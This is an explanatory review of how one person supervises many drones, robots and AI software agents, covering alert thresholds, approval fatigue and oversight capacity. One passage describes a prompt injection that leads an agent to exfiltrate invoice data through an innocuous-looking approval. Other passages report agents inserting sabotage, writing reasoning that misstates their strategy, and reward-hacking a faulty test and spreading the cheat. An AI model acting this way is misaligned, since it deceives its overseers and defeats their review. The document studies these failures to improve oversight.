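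There is better evidence for software that adjusts to people by taking over some of their tasks. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared this adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about half a standard deviation and improved performance by about a third of one. It worked best when it responded to an estimate of the person's state, and worst when it responded to a drop in performance. Some people found it stressful to have software take over whenever they faltered. These results may not carry over to software that removes explanations, because the person still has the task and may have to work out the missing information themselves.

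### Consent to a change

Vogl and colleagues tested whether people should have a say when the software adapts. Army aviators each completed four ten-minute sessions. Every combination of tasks had a workload score, calculated in advance. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software either took over a task or turned a switch red to suggest doing so, and the aviator decided. When the score fell below a lower limit, the software returned a task or suggested that the aviator take it back.

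When the aviators made the decision themselves, they scored higher on questions about what was going on (0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.64). This may overstate the benefit, because one question was which tasks had recently been automated, and people who had made that decision themselves were more likely to remember it. They scored lower on questions about the current state of the tasks (0.56, compared with 0.64). They also spent about half as much of their viewing time checking one of the automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as trust, although the aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

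In half of the sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a change. Vogl and colleagues concluded that this panel caused the harm from transparency described earlier, but their own averages mostly contradict that.

| Average | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at handling several tasks | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| System monitoring score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
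| Questions about what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Questions about what was going on | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Higher is better in the first four rows, where the differences were statistically significant. The workload ratings did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel made aviators do worse on all four measures, but the averages show that aviators did better with it on three. The researchers reversed the sign of the first two scores for their analysis, so a misread sign may explain the discrepancy. Unless the table is wrong, the study only weakly supports their advice to hide such panels by default. They also recommend showing the information on demand, which they did not test.

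In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) raises two objections to systems that monitor their operators. The first is that an operator often can't see why the system changed its behaviour, which signals triggered the change or how it interpreted her body's responses. The system gathers more and more information about her while she learns little about it. With an adaptive display, she may not even notice the change. If a drone's explanation disappears because the software classifies her as overloaded, she may conclude that the drone has nothing to explain.

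Longo's second objection is that an organisation may reuse the monitoring data. Measurements of heart rate or brain activity collected to prevent fatigue could later influence promotions or disciplinary cases, and employees may find it hard to refuse. The software may also misread people whose patterns of attention differ from those in its training data. Longo bases the objections on the literature rather than an experiment, but they do not depend on how well the software works. Telling the operator why the display changed would answer the first objection but not the second.

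### An agent reports for the units

A supervisor can also delegate the choice to an agent that manages the units and reports to her. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) introduced such an agent at the US Army Research Laboratory. RoboLeader monitors the robots, works out new routes when the situation changes and sends its suggestions to the supervisor in a chat window. She can accept a suggestion or make her own plan, and she deals with one source of messages instead of one for each robot.

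In an experiment described in *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments*, participants managed the routes of three vehicles while looking out for threats. With RoboLeader, which helped plan the routes, they detected more targets and reported a significantly lower workload than when they planned the routes by hand. This comparison shows that help with planning is useful, but not that one combined report is better than separate reports from the vehicles, because RoboLeader did some of the planning as well as the reporting.

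The number of robots still mattered when the agent helped. In an experiment described in the similarly titled *Roboleader*, participants with eight ground robots found significantly fewer targets and were less aware of the situation than those with four. RoboLeader helped plan the routes, but participants still had to find the targets themselves.

The agent's mistakes can also affect tasks that people do themselves. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, participants managed four robots with a version of RoboLeader that was either 60% or 90% reliable. Its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly missed events, and the type of error affected how well participants detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. These tasks all require people to look around, so participants may have changed where they looked to compensate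 for the agent's errors.

A single report also removes a way of catching mistakes. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that it is on course. If the drones' errors are independent, 0.4 reports are wrong on average, and the supervisor may notice that one drone's report conflicts with the others. Suppose instead that an agent compiles all 20 reports from one map, which has a 2% chance of being wrong. The average is still 0.4, but when the map is wrong, all 20 reports are wrong in a consistent way, so nothing on the display looks odd.

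Splitting the agent into several programs does not necessarily solve this. In the system that Mercado and colleagues simulated, separate agents chose the vehicles, planned their routes and monitored their progress, but the supervisor received one integrated plan. In the first convoy experiment, which also used RoboLeader, people who received no reasons for its recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A supervisor who can open a drone's own position report can check the agent, but she has to look often enough to catch a mistake, which uses some of the attention the agent was supposed to save.

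### Units report only exceptions

Under exception reporting, a unit that is working normally sends no message. The designer has to decide how likely a problem must be before the supervisor hears about it. If an interruption costs *c* seconds and dealing with a real problem saves *L* seconds, an alert is worth sending when the probability of a problem is higher than

*c* ÷ *L*

Akash and colleagues' armour problem has the same form. Heavy armour adds four seconds but saves 20 if there are gunmen, so it is worth wearing when the chance of gunmen is above 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. Just above that threshold, warnings would be worth sending even though nearly four out of five would be false alarms.

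Designers often have to choose between a few settings. In an invented example, a fleet of 20 drones registers 400 unusual events in an eight-hour shift. Twenty of the events are real problems, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each alert.

| Threshold | Alerts | Real problems flagged | Problems missed | Share of alerts that are real | Time spent on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 19 | 1 | 12% | 80 minutes |
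| Middle | 60 | 16 | 4 | 27% | 30 minutes |
| High | 15 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 7.5 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches six more problems and adds 22.5 minutes of work, or just under four minutes per problem. Lowering it again catches three more and adds 50 minutes, or almost 17 minutes per problem. The low threshold is therefore best if catching a problem is worth more than 17 minutes of her time, the high one if it is worth less than four, and the middle one if it is worth something in between.

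This calculation assumes that the supervisor treats the hundredth alert as seriously as the first. With the low threshold, seven out of eight alerts are false, and she may start to dismiss them unread. She would also receive 20 alerts an hour, well above the industrial alarm standard's limit of 12 for one person. With the middle threshold, she would receive 7.5 an hour, slightly above the standard's acceptable rate of six.

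### Which request comes first

When several units need help at once, software can rank their requests. Suppose three drones are waiting for one supervisor, and her help always prevents a drone from failing.

| Drone | Chance of failure without help | Cost of failure | Time to help | Expected saving | Saving per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $1,000 | 30 seconds | $900 | $30 |
| B | 20% | $10,000 | 40 seconds | $2,000 | $50 |
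| C | 60% | $1,000 | 10 seconds | $600 | $60 |

Drone A comes first if the software ranks by the chance of failure, B if it ranks by expected saving, and C if it ranks by saving per second. The supervisor may see only the drone at the top of the list and never learn which rule put it there.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early example of such ranking for large fleets of learning robots. At each step, the algorithm gives every robot a priority score and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free. The score can reflect whether the robot has broken a safety rule, how uncertain it is about its next action and how likely it is to fail. While a person controls a robot, the robot collects examples to learn from, so it should need less help later.

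Hoque and colleagues measured success as the robots' performance per unit of human effort. In simulations with 100 robots, their best algorithm scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. Trained software stood in for the human helpers, and it does not get tired or need time to work out what a robot was doing. The result therefore shows that the ranking matters, but not how well people would cope with being sent from robot to robot.

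Sirius-Fleet, a more recent system by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses a model to predict the results of a robot's next actions and calls a person if those results look abnormal. The criteria adapt as the robots improve, so it calls less often. This saves the supervisor's attention, but she also gets less practice, and the problems that still reach her are likely to be the unusual ones.

Designers also have to decide whether to show the rest of the queue. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, compared a queue that presented one alarm at a time, shortest job first, with one that showed all current alarms. Taking the shortest job first keeps the average wait low. Three problems that take 10, 30 and 80 seconds to solve wait an average of 17 seconds in that order and 63 seconds in the reverse order.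 But the longest job may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving. A supervisor can move an urgent job forward only if the display shows which jobs are waiting.

A ranking cannot help a unit that never requests attention. A robot may be more confident about a harmful choice than about a harmless one. The warehouse robot that carries off the wrong object would get a low score from any algorithm that measures only uncertainty or abnormal movement.

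### Problems that leave no trace

A supervisor knows about false alarms because she has to deal with them, but she may never hear about a problem that the software failed to flag. In the example with the middle threshold, the shift record lists 60 alerts, 16 real and 44 false, but not the four missed problems. Someone who judged the software by this record would conclude that it catches everything and interrupts too often, and would probably raise the threshold.

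The supervisor can miss a problem whether she, an adaptive display or an agent chooses the information. She doesn't request details about a drone that looks normal, the display may hide the detail that would have worried her, and the agent's report doesn't list what the agent overlooked. She can correct a bad choice only if another source of information reveals it.

Longo describes how a remote system might sort disaster victims by urgency and show the operator a category and a confidence score for each one. The operator cannot tell from the score whether movement, blood, dirt or skin tone made the assessment unreliable. If the log then records only that she approved the category, she may get the blame for an error she could not have detected. People under debris or indoors may not appear on the display at all, and in time being visible to the system could become a condition for rescue. Longo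 recommends marking the areas that the sensors could not cover and recording what the operator could have known when she decided.

Random checks would let the supervisor estimate how many problems go unflagged, which she cannot do from the alert record alone. With the middle threshold, 340 events per shift produce no alert, and four of them are real problems. If she checks a random tenth of these events, she spends 17 minutes per shift and finds an average of four problems in ten shifts. That is too few to protect the drones, but she can estimate from it that about 40 problems went unflagged in that time.

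However, these checks cover only events that the software registered as unusual. To find other problems, she would also have to check units chosen at random, including those with no unusual events. In the warehouse, she could find a robot that is moving normally but carrying the wrong object.

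## Do the findings hold for teams of AI software agents?

Most of the research on supervising many units concerns drones, ships and robots, but many people now supervise units that exist only as software. These AI agents are language models connected to tools, such as a file editor or an email account. An agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and repeats, so it can work for a long time without new instructions. One person may run several agents at once, for example one to fix a bug on a website, another to write tests and a third to add a page. Each agent produces plans, a long log of its actions, and requests for permission or a decision.

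For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who often run several AI agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, typically three. They divided up the work so that the agents would not edit the same files, kept notes on what they had asked each agent to do, and arranged their windows so they could see them all at a glance. They still missed requests, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they were busy with another.

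Nobody can read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. At 40 tokens per second, one minute of an agent's writing takes seven and a half minutes to read. Three agents writing nonstop for an hour would produce more than 22 hours of reading.

### A survey of tired workers

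A survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, suggests that overseeing AI can be exhausting (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*). People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work required little (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). People using up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, but self-reported productivity fell sharply among those using four or more.

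The survey can't show that oversight caused the strain, because people with demanding jobs may use more AI tools and also be more tired for other reasons. The workers also rated their own productivity. The lead researchers work for a consultancy with a commercial interest in how companies introduce AI.

The survey also counted tools, not agents supervised at the same time. A person who uses a chatbot, a translator, an image generator and a transcription program has four tools but may never supervise two at once. We therefore can't infer from the three-tool limit how many agents one person can handle, which is what fan-out is meant to estimate.

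"Brain fry" is the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. The survey question combined use, interaction and oversight, so it is unclear which of these tired the people who answered yes. ITPro reports a higher share in marketing (26%) than in software development (18%), so running several coding agents is evidently not the only cause.

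### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents do more than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the results too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve without thinking, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. These problems can go unnoticed until something harmful gets through, because reviewers keep approving the work.

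Many organisations still depend on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Agents with similar accuracy can also require quite different amounts of review. In another comparison the paper cites, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

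Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes that designers treat oversight as a way of allocating scarce attention. They would have to decide which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent should stop and ask. As with exception reporting, an interruption is justified only when the risk of letting the agent continue outweighs the disruption to the supervisor.

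*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from a model of reviewer fatigue that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Suppose that agents take 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If a program sends the supervisor only the 50 most suspicious actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, she has time to examine them properly and catches six. If it sends her all 500, she soon tires and catches only two of the ten. These numbers are invented, and the best number of requests depends on how fast a real person's attention declines.

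Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. An organisation could then detect saturation before the saturation does damage.

### What people approve

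Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the many requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. A perfect reviewer would have approved just as many if 97% of the commands were safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but they may have rejected safe plans that weren't what they wanted.

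An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because Anthropic knew which request testers should reject. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. The software blocked 937 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943.

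Anthropic used these results to defend a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the software blocked safe commands in this experiment. Software that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command, so we can't calculate how well this software told dangerous commands from safe ones.

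Reviewers of finished code also seem to become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. They approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, while the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become complacent or learned which kinds of changes were safe, or the code may have improved.

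*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, not growing trust. This is a problem for adaptive software that uses past decisions to predict what a user would allow. If a user approved the last 100 requests because she was tired, the software may predict that she no longer wants to be asked.

People also approve actions they have no way of judging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval was uninformative. For example, a request to run the command "python3 setup.py" shows only the script's name, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

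### Requests that explain more

Even a fully explained command can look harmless if the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

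Hossain and colleagues tested how much information people need to catch such cases. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. One group saw a short description of the action, and another also saw its exact details. A third group also saw the user's instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last group saw the same facts as the third, but the display linked the relevant steps and summarized their combined effect in a short statement. One such statement was that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

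| | Short description | With exact details | With instructions and log | Same facts, organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55% | 43% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Harmless requests approved | 92% | 90% | 87.5% | 86% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, unweighted) | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

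The sensitivity row is a rough calculation from the group totals. It suggests the extra information made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse.

But people with the log took more than twice as long as those with the short description, and their workload was 17 points higher. Most of the fuller displays in the vehicle experiments did calculations for people, whereas the log only gave them more to read.

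Organising the facts saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. It may also have helped people catch more harmful requests, but after adjustment the difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, each group approved 7 of 30.

The extra time adds up when several agents make requests. If three agents each made 100 requests a day and every decision took the median time, the supervisor would spend 82 minutes a day on them with the short description, 193 with the log and 166 with the organised version. She would have time for this much reading only if most requests never reached her.

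Even the group with the short description in Hossain's experiment refused 45% of the harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6%. Half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to expect them, and they had no other task. Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request per session while working on something else. Real supervisors are more like Anthropic's testers, so the table probably overstates how many harmful requests people would catch in daily work.

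### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on supervising agents that work in parallel. They built ParallelPilot, a set of tools that works alongside existing coding agents. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, warns when two of them would change the same file, and summarises each agent's log. A dashboard shows a card for each task, which blinks when an agent is waiting for an answer. Sixteen people each worked on two software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, for up to 20 minutes per project.

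| Averages for 16 people | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People also reported spending less effort keeping track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong.

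The experiment can't show whether the dashboard or the planning helped more, because people used all of ParallelPilot's features together. Most participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel. Nobody had to review the agents' code, and in real projects reviewing can take up much of the time saved. The experiment shows that ParallelPilot helps people keep several agents busy, but not that it helps them notice when the agents' work is wrong.

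Noticing mistakes is hard even with a single agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never did the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

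Tools that speed up the search for errors may not solve this problem. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's log faster also gave them more false confidence. Similarly, fuller displays in the vehicle experiments often made people more inclined to agree with the software.

### Where software differs from vehicles

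Limited attention, the effort of reading and complacency all appear in studies of software agents too. But the supervisor of software agents has an important advantage because most of the work can wait. A drone uses up its battery while it waits for an answer and may crash, whereas a coding agent only loses time. If each agent works on its own copy of the files, the supervisor can also discard a bad result.

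A supervisor doesn't always have to watch her agents work. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could ignore the agents until the work was done and then review the results. Reviewing afterwards lets the supervisor choose when to read, but she may have just as much to read, and reviewing a large task this way could be much harder.

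Experienced users seem to use this freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. The drone pilots who left more to the automation when they had 15 drones made a similar change.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file or deleting the only copy of a database. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible, and Reid and colleagues would let software handle reversible, low-risk actions. People may also have little time to intervene when agents give each other work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that such delegation shortens the time between a failure and its consequences.

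Supervisors of software agents usually have no map, which is a disadvantage. On a map, a drone supervisor can see at a glance that two drones are close together or that one has left its route. Two coding agents that are about to change the same file have no positions on a screen, and one agent's log may contain nothing about the other. ParallelPilot's diagram of tasks partly replaces the map, but a person or software must work out in advance which tasks conflict.

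The supervisor also can't assume that an agent's written reasons are accurate. When a drone's display shows that a route bends to avoid a no-fly zone, that reason can come directly from the calculation that produced the route. A language model writes its reasoning as text, and Reid and colleagues point out that this text does not always match the strategy the model acts on. They still consider it one of the best available ways to understand an agent's decision.

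In the SAT model, the reasoning on a display (level 2) may therefore be wrong even when the agent's recorded actions (level 1) are right. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions and each file's origin, not from the agent's own account. A supervisor can check the agent's explanation against such a record, although this again takes time.

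### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a particular test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct solution that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

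Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

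The comparison between 44% and 2% wasn't randomised, but in separate experiments Vaid controlled what each agent saw, and seeing a teammate's cheat made agents much more likely to cheat. How far cheating spreads depends on the task and the model. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

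A supervisor who looked at these agents one at a time could easily miss the pattern. Testing one agent in isolation would suggest that cheating is rare. A dashboard that showed only test results would mark the cheating agents as successful, so they would appear to be working normally, like the warehouse robot carrying the wrong object. If she read one agent's code closely, she might find the cheat, but not where it came from or which other agents had seen it.

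It seems to follow that a display for a team of agents should show who has read whose work, though this is an inference, as Vaid studied only the agents and did not test any displays. Suppose the supervisor finds one cheater and can check six more agents. If she checks its six neighbours and the 44% rate holds for them, she will find two or three more on average, whereas she will probably find none among six agents without a cheating neighbour.

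Reid and colleagues likewise propose a diagram of how information flows between agents. But a network of 256 agents with six neighbours each has 768 links, too many to follow at once. The display could hide them until the supervisor selects a suspicious agent, then show only that agent's neighbours.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the record labeled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it did not. A supervisor who only reads finished work may therefore catch the first cheat too late to keep other agents from copying it.
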